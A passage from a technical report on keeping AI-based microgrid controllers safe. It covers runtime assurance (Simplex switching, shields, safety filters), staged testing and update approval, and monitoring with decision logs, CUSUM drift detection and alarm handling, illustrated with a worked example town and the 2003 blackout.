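4. If the plan fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next step of the last plan it stored.

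In the town, a plan might be to discharge the battery at 300 kW for five minutes, then run the generator at 600 kW, disconnect 400 kW of load and remain in that state. If the next plan fails the check, the module carries out the rest of this one.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, if the check is correct and a safe plan exists at the start. They also proved that the learning controller keeps control throughout if its actions always leave a safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan.

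The experiments involved robots and simulated F-16 aircraft, not microgrids. For the aircraft, the fallback was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With the check, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. The check made the system less cautious here, letting the aircraft fly more directly and come within 1,600 feet of each other.

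For a microgrid, the main difficulty is finding a safe state that the system can hold indefinitely. A robot can stop, but an islanded town running on diesel is safe only until the fuel runs out. The operator would have to accept a weaker requirement, such as a plan that keeps the town safe until the next fuel delivery.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) also moves part of the proof to run time, for barrier certificates that are neural networks. The computation needed to check such a certificate in every state grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ combinations. The paper's monitor checks only the states that the system could reach soon. It has to look ahead by the duration of the emergency response plus two observation intervals, and finish the calculation within one interval.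 For a town with five-minute observations and a ten-minute generator start, it would have to look 20 minutes ahead. The case study was a satellite rendezvous.

### Simulating each action first

A shield doesn't need a certificate or a stored plan if it simulates each proposed action and blocks those with bad results. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one on Grid2Op, a simulator researchers use to compare controllers for high-voltage grids. At each step, the learning controller proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the result one step ahead, and if any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, it replaces the proposed action with doing nothing.

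In the stress test, a line failed during each run, and the controller had to keep the grid going for 200 steps. Malik compared a plain learning controller with a two-level one, which first chooses a general goal for the layout of the network. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
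| Plain, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain controller's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, with loading peaking at 114% on average. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as a rule that holds however bad the controller is. A likely reason is that one line's failure can overload others, and the shield's fallback of doing nothing doesn't relieve them. The two-level controller did much better and needed its shield only about once in four runs, so the controller itself probably accounts for most of the improvement, but Malik gives no stress-test result for it without a shield.

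The test on the larger grid provides even less evidence that the shield prevents collapse, because the plain controller survived without one. It completed all 200 steps with a peak loading of 88%, although none of the controllers had trained on this grid. The two-level controller with a safety filter also survived, with a peak loading of 87% and 12.4 blocked actions per run.

Looking one step ahead is also not enough when equipment responds slowly. Suppose the town's battery is at 890 kWh, the generator is off, and the controller proposes to discharge at 1,000 kW. A one-step shield predicts 807 kWh after five minutes, which is above the floor, and allows the discharge. But the generator needs ten minutes to start. Even if the shield then disconnects every ordinary load, the clinic and the other priority loads will take the battery down to 773 kWh, below the floor, while the generator starts.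 Malik suggests simulating several steps as future work. For the town, the simulation should cover at least the generator's start time.

### Between the schedule and the equipment

A simulation can also miss what happens between two decisions. A scheduler treats commands as if they took effect at once, but batteries and generators respond at different speeds. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) addresses this problem for direct-current microgrids. In the paper's simulated system, the response times are 0.2 seconds for a supercapacitor (a small, very fast energy store), one second for a battery and five seconds for a generator.

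They model each device as a simple lag:

τ dP/dt + P = P_ref

where P is the actual power, P_ref the commanded power and τ the response time. Suppose a schedule raises a generator with τ = 5 seconds from 180 to 600 kW and cuts the battery by 420 kW at the same moment. After five seconds the generator has reached only about 445 kW, and something else has to supply most of the missing 155 kW. The schedule balances at both ends of the change but not during it. In a direct-current microgrid, the shortfall pulls the voltage down.

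Manufacturers rarely disclose how their devices work inside, so Zhou and Zhu slow each command to a pace that the device can follow. This makes the device's response predictable without a detailed model of its internals, and they calculate a bound on the remaining error. A safety filter then recalculates the commands every 0.1 seconds, looking for the smallest change to the scheduler's commands that keeps the voltage and the supercapacitor's charge within their limits, with a heavy penalty for disconnecting load.

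Zhou and Zhu simulated four 15-second emergencies: a power shortage, a sudden swing from shortage to surplus, violent fluctuations in renewable output, and an unsafe command when stored energy was low. Without the filter, the main voltage broke its limit within 0.2 seconds in all four. With the filter, it stayed within about 2% of its 3,000 V target, although the voltages on the solar and wind side deviated by up to 8% in one case.

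The four emergencies were designed to make the unfiltered commands fail, so the results don't show how often a filter would be needed. The filter was also compared with no intervention, whereas a real microgrid would already have some fast voltage control. The method would need changes before the example town could use it, because the town runs on alternating current and must also control frequency.

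A filter has an advantage over a switch because it leaves the learning controller in charge. Suppose the town's controller proposes to discharge at 1,000 kW when the battery holds 850 kWh. A Simplex module would switch all control to the fallback. A filter would cut the discharge to 600 kW, which takes the battery to its floor in five minutes, and change the rest of the schedule only as much as the power balance requires. But if no combination of commands satisfies every limit, the filter has no solution, and the town still needs a fallback or a person to decide which limit to relax.

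### What the guarantees depend on

All of these methods rely on a model of the microgrid. A module that ignored the battery's loss of capacity in the cold snap would switch to the fallback at a reading of 44%, calculating that the battery held about 880 kWh. The battery would actually hold 660 kWh, so the switch would come too late to protect the four-hour reserve. The 2025 version of the Simplex method and Zhou and Zhu's filter both tolerate some model error, but someone has to choose how much, and an allowance based on measurements from a mild autumn may be too small for January.

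The readings must also be accurate. If the charge reading freezes at 60%, as in the earlier example, a module that uses the same sensor as the learning controller will never switch, however empty the battery is. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can repeat the planner's error in this way, and recommends using partly independent evidence in protective layers. The town could cheaply add a separate meter to the battery's output. After an hour at 300 kW, the meter would show that 300 kWh had left the battery, even though the charge reading was still 60%. The module could then estimate the remaining charge from the meter and act on the lower of the two figures.

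The dangerous cases in Damare and colleagues' experiment did not test this weakness, because they exploited errors in the neural network while the decision module still had correct readings. An attacker who could falsify the module's readings might prevent it from switching at all.

The generator may not start when the module switches to the fallback. The town's fallback then can't keep the battery above its floor, even with all ordinary loads disconnected, because the clinic and the other priority loads still need 200 kW. The envelope allows for this by releasing the reserve once both the main grid and the generator are unavailable. The fallback therefore needs another mode that disconnects all ordinary loads and runs the priority loads from the battery for four hours. This gives people time to repair the generator or bring in another.

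The decision module is also software, and an error in it can leave the limits unenforced. But it is much smaller than a neural network, so an engineer can inspect it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unproven controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one doesn't stop the module.

None of the proofs covers a fleet. Suppose 200 connected towns use the same module and each town's battery is discharging at 500 kW during an expensive evening hour. If all the batteries fall to 883 kWh in the same five minutes, every module will stop the discharge and the towns will draw another 100 MW from the main grid. Each module will have worked correctly, as the automation in Virginia's data centres did. A vendor could reduce the danger by having each town lower its discharge gradually, starting at a slightly different charge level from the others.

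### What caution costs

A decision module that switches too early wastes some of the learning controller's benefit. In the winter outage that began at seven, the battery held 1,000 kWh and was losing 25 kWh every five minutes. The reserve rule alone would have let the town keep every house powered until 7.40. With a threshold of 883 kWh, the module switches at 7.25, when the charge is 875 kWh, and 300 kW of ordinary load goes off 15 minutes earlier. The 75 kWh saved stays in the battery and could run the priority loads for another 22 minutes.

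The module can hold back much less energy if it runs more often than the scheduler. The battery can lose at most 17 kWh in one minute, so a module that checks every minute could wait until the charge falls to 817 kWh, and in this outage it would switch at 7.37. The benefit is larger over a year in connected mode. With the electricity prices used earlier and a reserve that applies all year, holding back an extra 83 kWh costs the town about $6,100 a year, while holding back 17 kWh costs about $1,200. Checking even more often would gain little because the possible 40 kWh error in the charge reading would already be the largest part of the margin, so a more accurate sensor would be a better investment than a faster computer.

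The module also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the charge rose above 883 kWh, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes, and the generator would keep starting and stopping. BC-Simplex returns control only when the system is likely to stay recoverable for several periods. For the town, allowing for three periods at full discharge would mean waiting until the battery held 1,050 kWh.

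On the winter evening, that takes a long time. The battery is at 875 kWh and can't recharge until demand falls below the generator's 600 kW. If demand drops to 500 kW at eleven, with every house reconnected, the spare 100 kW will take another hour and three-quarters to fill the gap. The fallback would control the microgrid from 7.25 until 12.45, whereas in Damare and colleagues' experiment it did so for a few hundredths of a second at a time.

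A fallback that acts so briefly can be crude, but the town's fallback has to make decisions for more than five hours. It could satisfy every proof in this field by disconnecting the same three neighbourhoods each time, so it must also follow the rule on rotating outages. That makes it more complicated and harder to prove safe.

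## What should be tested before the AI takes control, and after each update?

Runtime assurance enforces the limits, but it can't guarantee that the generator will start, that messages will arrive on time, or that the learning controller will make sensible decisions within those limits, so all three need testing.

Two official documents suggest an order for testing. Jhala and colleagues describe the Department of Energy's practice as simulation, then laboratory prototypes, then field trials. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the guidance from nine security agencies, recommends starting on a test rig, then using realistic equipment that serves no customers, and only then testing in production. Neither document sets pass criteria, and both leave a large step between the laboratory and a live microgrid. Operators can add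 two stages in between. In shadow operation, the learning controller proposes actions while the existing controller runs the equipment. Under limited authority, the learning controller runs the equipment, but within a narrower range than the full envelope.

The pass marks in this table are illustrative:

| Stage | What runs the town | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Existing controller | No limit broken in 3,000 random days, and every deliberate fault handled |
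| Hardware in the loop | Existing controller | All standard tests passed, plus the 50 worst cases from simulation |
| Shadow operation | Existing controller | A winter and a summer of proposals, with every large disagreement explained |
| Limited authority | Learning controller, connected mode only | Six months without a serious fault, then several planned island tests |
| Full authority | Learning controller, within the envelope | None, but monitoring continues |

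### Simulation and the digital twin

Training the controller in simulation keeps its random actions from affecting customers. To approve the controller, the town needs a digital twin, which is a simulation that engineers keep matched to one particular system using that system's measurements. According to Jhala and colleagues, the controller learns the right behavior only if the simulator represents the parts of the microgrid that matter for the task.

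A digital twin can't include everything. Jhala and colleagues report that a sub-second simulation of a network with about 30 buses (points where lines and equipment meet) can have more than 700 states, such as currents and the internal variables of inverters. For larger networks, simulating a few seconds may take several hours; if five seconds took three hours, simulating a day would take almost six years.

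The example town therefore needs two models. A simple one with five-minute steps can test the schedule, provided it includes the battery's loss of capacity in the cold, the generator's ten-minute start and the chance of generator failure. A detailed one can cover the inverters' behaviour in the ten seconds after the switch to the main grid opens, and can leave out the price of diesel. Jhala and colleagues suggest using AI to approximate the slowest parts of the physics. That would allow more tests, but a learned approximation, like the controller, can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so engineers should rerun the most important cases on the full model.

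With a fast model, the town can run enough tests to estimate how often the controller fails. If the controller passes n randomly chosen days without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For a rate below one day in 1,000, it would have to pass 3,000 days, which takes a little over eight hours at ten seconds per simulated day. One failure in 1,000 days may be acceptable for a single town, but 200 towns with that rate would have a failure every five days on average.

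Random days are mostly easy ones, so the engineers should also test deliberately hard cases, such as a week at −25 °C, a charge reading that has stopped updating or a generator that won't start. They should run the tests with runtime assurance on to see how the whole system performs, and again with it off to see how far the controller depends on being corrected, because a good overall result can hide that dependence.

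Tests in the digital twin are useful only if the twin is accurate. If a vendor trains and tests its controller in the same simulator, the tests won't reveal the simulator's errors. The operator should first replay last winter's weather, demand and commands through the twin and compare the predicted battery charge with the recorded charge. Passing this check doesn't show that the twin will be accurate in conditions that haven't yet occurred.

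### A real controller on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the computer that the town will install, connected to a second computer that simulates the microgrid in real time. This can reveal slow replies, lost messages and mistakes in how the software communicates with the equipment. For example, the controller might send a positive number to discharge the battery while the inverter treats it as an order to charge. If an islanded town were 300 kW short and the controller ordered the battery to supply that amount, the battery would draw 300 kW instead, and the shortage would grow to 600 kW. A pure simulation can easily miss this mistake if the same engineer wrote both the controller and the simulated inverter.

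A simulated day now takes a real day, so repeating the 3,000 random days would take more than eight years. The town should instead run the cases that came closest to a limit in simulation. The test also can't reveal faults in the real versions of equipment that is still simulated, such as a weak starter battery in the generator.

*Microgrids* (2026), a test specification that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in June, covers hardware-in-the-loop tests of scheduling, forecasting, mode changes and black start, followed by on-site tests. It recommends the hardware-in-the-loop stage for microgrids of about a megawatt or more. The example town just meets that threshold, but a sign error is just as possible in a village of 50 houses. A vendor could test its standard product once in the laboratory, so that each village would need only the on-site tests.

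### What IEEE 2030.8 tests

IEEE 2030.8 is the companion to IEEE 2030.7 and sets out how to test the dispatch and transition functions. Each test specifies the initial conditions, an initiating event and the measurements to take. A typical test starts with the microgrid in island mode, switches on the largest available load, and checks that the frequency returns to its nominal value.

Jimeno, Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the applicability of the IEEE 2030.8 standard*, applied the standard to a laboratory microgrid in Spain with two 50 kW inverters and a controller that did not use machine learning. The controller passed 12 of 15 tests. In two of the failures, an inverter tripped and the controller didn't detect the loss, so it never restored the frequency in island mode or the scheduled power exchange in connected mode. In the third, the main grid failed but the microgrid,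 which could not disconnect automatically, stayed connected. This could endanger people repairing the line.

These are serious faults, and a short list of fixed scenarios was enough to find them. Jimeno and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the standard. It leaves the choice of specific test cases to the test engineer, and it does not separate minor failures from major ones. A slow return to 50 Hz could therefore count the same as a live line that a repair crew believes is dead.

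Fixed test scenarios suit a conventional controller because its responses follow a few known rules. If a droop controller copes with a load step of 100 kW, an engineer can reasonably expect it to cope with 60 kW. Engineers can't make the same inference about a neural network, which may fail between the tested points. Damare and colleagues' search found at most eight dangerous cases in 100,000 starting states. If dangerous states were that rare, 15 randomly chosen tests would have less than a 1 in 800 chance of finding one.

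A vendor could also train its controller to pass the published scenarios without improving it in other situations, so the assessor should keep some scenarios secret and replace them after use. A test that ends when the frequency settles also can't reveal a scheduler that leaves the battery empty four hours later.

The standard is still useful as a minimum, since a learning controller that fails to disconnect from a grid that has lost power should not proceed. IEEE authorised a revision on 26 March 2026, according to its page for the *Standard for the Testing of Microgrid Controllers*. The revision is an opportunity to add random and undisclosed test scenarios.

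### Shadow operation

Shadow operation tests the learning controller on real data, including the missing readings, unusual demand and poor forecasts that the twin lacks. The operator needs to review only the proposals that differ substantially from the existing controller's. If the two controllers differ by more than 300 kW in 2% of intervals, the operator has about six cases a day to examine, which takes about 12 minutes at two minutes each.

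The main weakness is that the learning controller's proposals are never carried out, so its later readings don't reflect them. Suppose it proposes to discharge the battery at 500 kW in every interval from six to ten in the evening, while the existing controller keeps the battery full. The proposals add up to 2,000 kWh, the battery's whole capacity, but at ten the learning controller still receives a reading of 100%. Each proposal looks reasonable, but together they would have left the clinic without a reserve. To detect this, the engineers have to run the twin alongside, apply the proposals to a simulated battery, and feed that battery's charge level back to a second copy of the learning controller.

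Rare events also take time to appear. If the main grid fails at random, six times a year on average, a three-month trial has a 22% chance of including no outage. A full year would almost certainly include one and would cover every season, but the town would lose a year of the controller's savings. If the town spends $500,000 a year on energy and the controller would save 6.7%, as Salaorni and colleagues' controller did compared with the best fixed rule, the delay would cost $33,500. Six months that include the coldest and hottest weeks might be a fair compromise for a town that has tested its twin well.

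### Limited and full authority

Limited authority is the first stage in which each of the controller's decisions affects the next. The town could begin in connected mode, where the main grid can compensate for mistakes, and let the controller use the battery only between 60% and 90% charge. At the lower limit, 1,200 kWh would remain, enough to run the priority loads for six hours. This stage can reveal that frequent switching overheats the battery or that a command takes longer to carry out than the twin predicted.

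It won't show how the controller manages an emergency in island mode. The operator can approximate one by opening the switch on a mild weekday with the generator running and a crew on site, then repeating the test at night and in winter. But no responsible operator would disable the generator during a week at −25 °C as a test. The evidence for the worst cases will always come from simulation and laboratory hardware, so granting full authority relies partly on runtime assurance to handle conditions nobody could test.

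CISA and its partner agencies are more cautious. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also suggest safety thresholds that bring in a person when the system crosses them. Although a strict reading of the first recommendation would keep the AI in shadow operation, the second is compatible with giving it full authority within an operating envelope.

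### Explanations as evidence

An operator who can't read a neural network might ask for explanations of its decisions. A common type of explanation ranks the inputs by how much they influenced one decision. For the stormy summer night, it might show that the next day's solar forecast most influenced the choice to empty the battery, and that the storm warning had no influence. An engineer who saw this during testing would know to check the reward.

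Jhala and colleagues consider explainability a prerequisite for utilities' trust and regulators' approval. CISA and its partners encourage operators to explore the available explainability tools, but note that these exist mainly to help developers and call their adequacy for operational technology "an open question". That doubt is justified, because an explanation from these tools simplifies what the network does, so it can be plausible and wrong, and it covers only one of 105,000 decisions a year.

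Energy companies have discussed the same problem in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab. The February session concerned a generative AI system for organising equipment records. Engineers need to see the system's reasons, its confidence and a record of everything it changed (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026). Participants in the July session, on investment decisions, took a stricter position, concluding that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if it can't be explained or challenged (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026).

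That rule is sensible for a decision that takes months and commits money for decades, but applied to a battery setting that lasts five minutes, it could exclude a neural network that had passed every test. In May 2026 Ofgem added a practice on proportionate explainability to its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, and microgrids need the same proportionate approach.

Explanations of the controller's decisions are most useful when engineers treat them as predictions to check. If an explanation indicates that the charge reading barely affected a decision, an engineer can change the reading from 80% to 40% in simulation. If the controller then acts very differently, the explanation was wrong. The test result is better evidence for approval than the explanation.

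### Certificates and sandboxes

The town's council can't yet ask for a certificate because, according to Jhala and colleagues, a path to certifying AI in microgrids still has to be defined. They write that it should fit utilities' existing procedures for accepting new equipment. They also want the tests to cover faults and unusual conditions, and to measure decision speed and robustness as well as accuracy. CISA and its partners add that international technical standards for AI are written mostly for ordinary information technology.

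Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules, could supply some of the missing evidence. Ofgem's AI Reg Lab has produced findings from three sessions since October 2025, but it is a table-top exercise in which participants discuss a use of AI with experts and don't run it (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab call for submissions*). Participants at the first session stressed human oversight, audit trails and kill switches (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2025). These views are reasonable, but they don't show whether any controller is safe, and Ofgem does not adopt the later sessions' findings as its own policy.

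Ofgem has decided to run a 12-month pilot of a technical sandbox, in which companies test AI systems on agreed data, separately from live operations (*AI technical sandbox consultation outcome*, 2026). The first tests should begin in early 2027, and Ofgem expects to publish lessons by the end of that year, so there are no results yet. Many of the 32 respondents to the consultation wanted tests of the whole workflow, not just the model, which would help reveal the interface faults described above. The IET, an engineering institution, pointed out in response to an earlier call for input that such a sandbox needs suitable digital twins and representative data.

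Taking part in the sandbox will not count as approval. Lead applicants must be licensees, market participants or operators of essential services, so any other software company has to join as a partner. The sandbox covers only the early stages, and a live trial that needed an exemption from existing rules would have to go through Ofgem's separate Energy Regulation Sandbox. Ofgem is also consulting on good practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*.

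### A retrained controller is a new controller

Test results for one version of a neural network are weak evidence about a retrained version, because retraining can change every number in the network at once and may erase some of what it had learned. When an engineer corrects a conventional controller, colleagues can read the changed lines and test the functions that depend on them.

After an update, the town doesn't have to repeat most of the hardware tests if the computer and the connections are the same. The simulations take little effort to repeat, so the engineers should rerun all of them, add every case in which an earlier version failed, and compare the two versions' decisions on the same days. A few weeks of shadow operation can follow. Periodic testing alone would not be enough, because the IEC specification lets the manufacturer, integrator or owner choose the interval, and a retrained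 controller could run for months before the next test.

For a controller that keeps learning in service, the simplest solution is to let a copy learn in the background while the approved version stays fixed, and to treat each replacement of the approved version as an update.

### Three ways to approve updates

A regulator can require approval of every version, agree in advance which changes are acceptable, or rely on automatic rollback, in which software restores the previous version when something goes wrong. Suppose that a full approval costs the town $30,000 in engineering time and fees. A plan for acceptable changes costs $40,000 to prepare and $2,000 in tests per update, and a rollback system costs $5,000 to install and $1,000 a year to maintain. With four updates a year, the town would pay:

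| Approach | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every version | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Changes agreed in advance | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| Automatic rollback alone | $6,000 | $1,000 |

The controller saves only $33,500 a year, so the cost of approving every version to prevent untested changes would make frequent updates pointless. The town would probably retrain the controller once a year or not at all, and would keep running it after it no longer matched the town's demand.

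US medical-device law offers an alternative. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a plan for future changes together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what the risks are. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

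The town's plan might allow the vendor to retrain the same network on new local data if the result passes fixed tests on the twin. A new reward, a larger battery or control over more equipment would need fresh approval. The plan should require each version to be compared with the one the regulator originally approved, because small changes accumulate. If the plan allowed each update to reduce the average evening reserve by 2% relative to the previous version, 12 updates could cut it from 1,200 kWh to about 940 kWh.

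Rollback can restore the old software within seconds, but it helps only after something has gone wrong, and it can't recover the energy that the new version has already taken from the battery. The old version may also be unsuitable by then, for instance if the town has replaced its battery. CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for returning to a system without AI, which for the town would be the fallback controller. The town should also decide when updates install, so that a new version doesn't start on the evening of a storm.

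A small operator would do best to combine an agreed plan with rollback. The vendor should do most of the work on the plan, since it could prepare one for all its customers. Split among 200 towns, the $40,000 would come to $200 each, but every town would still have to test updates on its own twin.

A vendor with 200 customers should also release each update in steps. Suppose an update contains the flaw described earlier, which makes every site that has installed it fail together on about one night in 100. A month's trial in five towns would have only about a 26% chance of revealing the flaw, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 nights. Keeping half of the towns one version behind would give better protection, because a flaw in the newest version could then disable at most 100 towns on the same night, and the others could send crews to help.

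## What should be monitored, and how much of it should the regulator see?

A vendor that keeps half its towns one version behind can also compare the two halves, if the towns collect the right data. Once a learning controller is in charge, new evidence about it comes mainly from monitoring, which has to cover the physical network, the controller's behaviour and the results for customers. Until midnight on the stormy summer night described earlier, voltage and frequency were normal and every customer had power. The only sign of trouble was that the controller was emptying the battery with a thunderstorm in the forecast.

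### Three levels of monitoring

The town needs readings of voltage, frequency, power flows, battery charge and the position of every switch. *Enhanced System Supervision and Control* (Dimeas, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2025) lists missing measurements among the main problems of distribution grids, and a small town will have gaps too. If a learned state estimator fills them, the operator's display should mark which values are estimates.

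The operator should track the controller's inputs, outputs and version, how close each decision comes to a limit, and how often runtime assurance overrules the controller. In Malik's tests, the shield blocked one controller far more often than another. An operator who recorded only the commands that reached the equipment would miss that difference.

The results for customers are who lost power, when and for how long, with a separate record for priority loads. A possible division of the data is:

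| Level | Stays on site | Goes to the operator | Goes to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Detailed recordings of voltage and current around each disturbance | Readings every five minutes, alarms at once | Monthly: time outside each limit, lowest battery reserve |
| Controller | Full decision log, kept for two years | Overrides and version changes at once, forecast errors daily | Monthly: version, number of overrides, forecast error, drift alarms |
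| Customers | Individual meter readings | Outages at once, by switch group | Quarterly: outages by neighbourhood and for priority loads. Yearly: outage indices |

Monthly summaries are enough for the regulator to find a town that needs attention, as long as serious events reach it faster and it can demand the complete log for any day. It should request logs for some days chosen at random, perhaps two a quarter, so that the operator can't pick flattering ones. If the regulator received all the data live, nobody would read it all, and a regulator that missed a warning it had received would share the blame for the outage.

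The operator might still edit a log before handing it over. To make such edits detectable, the site can send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that software computes from the file. The code reveals nothing about the town, but it no longer matches the log if anyone later changes a single character.

### The minimum decision log

CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the records, distinct from any person or ordinary machine. Reconstructing a decision takes slightly more. This is how the entry might look for the winter outage described earlier, when the decision module overruled the controller at 7.25:

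| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 19:25:00 |
| Versions | Controller 3.2, decision module 1.4, operating envelope of 1 November |
| Inputs, with quality flags | Island mode, battery 875 kWh, demand 900 kW, diesel 600 kW, solar 0 kW, forecasts attached, all readings current |
| Proposed action | Discharge battery at 300 kW, disconnect nothing |
| Result of the check | Rejected, battery below 883 kWh |
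| Command sent, and by whom | Fallback controller: battery 0 kW, disconnect groups 2, 5 and 6 |
| Measured result at 19:30 | Battery 875 kWh, demand 600 kW |

An engineer can use this entry and a stored copy of version 3.2 to rerun the neural network on the same inputs and check that it makes the same proposal. They can then change one input at a time to find out what the decision depended on. The log must also include any information the controller carries over from earlier readings and any random numbers it uses to make its choice.

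At 5 kB per entry, a year of decisions takes up about 530 MB, which fits on a cheap memory card. But the log can't show fast events. The six faults in Virginia in July 2024 occurred within 82 seconds, so a five-minute log would have recorded at most one entry during them. The site also needs detailed recordings, but it can delete all except the few seconds around each disturbance.

### Detecting drift with a cumulative sum

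*An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in microgrid energy management, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for instance when a sensor wears out. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as higher demand on equally cold evenings after households buy heat pumps. Comparing new inputs with the training data can reveal data drift, while concept drift shows up in the forecast errors.

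A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small errors that point in the same direction. Each evening, the operator subtracts the forecast peak demand from the actual peak to get the error x, and calculates

y = (x − μ) / σ

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors from a period when the forecast worked well. The allowance k keeps random errors from accumulating, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects forecasts that are too high.

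Suppose the town's errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 40 kW, and the operator uses k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Evening | Error x (kW) | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 90 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 40 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 70 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The alarm sounds on the eighth evening, although no single error is unusual. The errors since C was last zero average 55 kW, roughly the load 27 heat pumps would add.

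*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of checks before an alarm for a two-sided CUSUM with these settings. It also gives the number for a simpler rule that reacts to any single error beyond three standard deviations. For the town, each check is one evening:

| Shift in the average error | CUSUM | Single-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 evenings | 370 evenings |
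| 20 kW | 38 | 155 |
| 40 kW | 10 | 44 |
| 120 kW | 2.6 | 2 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so the town could sensibly run both. The figures assume a sudden shift and independent errors, but households install about one heat pump a week, and a cold spell can push the errors in the same direction for several evenings, which makes false alarms more common. Pumps installed in April add nothing to evening demand until autumn, so the alarm may come half a year later.

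Some drift tests are more sophisticated than CUSUM. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with drift inserted at known points. On average, CUSUM ranked between about 6th and 12th, depending on the type of drift. SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, and most detectors were worse at detecting gradual drift than abrupt drift. The ranking may not hold for a microgrid, because the team monitored classifiers rather than demand forecasts and shuffled the data, which removed any seasonal pattern. CUSUM is still a reasonable start for a small operator because an engineer can check it on paper.

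The same test works on any daily figure. For example, applying it to the energy left in the battery at midnight could reveal that a controller has gradually started to keep less in reserve, even if its forecasts are as good as ever.

### Why most alarms are false

An anomaly detector that examines every decision runs 288 times a day, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal intervals, the operator receives about 86 false alarms a month. Suppose there is one real anomaly a month and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are real is then

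0.9 / (0.9 + 86.4) ≈ 1%

If each false alarm from this detector takes 15 minutes to check and staff time costs $60 an hour, the town spends about $15,500 a year checking them, nearly half of the $33,500 that the controller saves. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the detector as 99% accurate. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur.

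One remedy is to wait for a second flag in a row. Another is to combine several detectors, as *DriftGuard* (2026) does for supply-chain forecasts by signalling drift only when at least three of its four detectors agree. If every flag were independent of the others, and a real anomaly lasted long enough to be checked twice, the results for the town would be:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per month | Real anomalies caught | Share of alarms that are real |
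|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 86 | 90% | 1% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.9 | 81% | 48% |
| Three of four detectors | 0.03 | 95% | 97% |

Errors are probably not independent. If one false flag in five repeats five minutes later because the unusual weather that caused it hasn't changed, the two-flag rule produces 17 false alarms a month, and only about 4% of alarms are real. Four detectors that use the same frozen sensor can all be wrong at once, so at least one should use a separate meter. Waiting for a second flag also delays the alarm by five minutes, which is acceptable for a worn battery but too long for a sudden fall in frequency.

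Operators can also sort alarms by their possible consequences. An odd charge reading at 1,900 kWh can go on a list for the morning, while the same oddity at 900 kWh in island mode should trigger a phone call. *Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024) describes a prototype for Australia's grid operator that is designed to combine related alarms with outage records and market notices into one description of an incident. This could cut the number of messages considerably, but the model that groups the alarms would also need monitoring.

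### Monitoring the monitor

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed a silent failure of the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, as one of the direct causes.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled while processing an event shortly after 14:14, and the control room received no further alarms. Its server failed at 14:41. The program, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers sent automatic messages to the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm software was still frozen.

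For over an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the system had failed, despite several clues. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected, and FirstEnergy had no record of it. Chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling but drew flat lines. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition, and discounted what callers told them. Most of the system was still collecting valid data, so an operator who knew about the failure could have checked the grid by hand.

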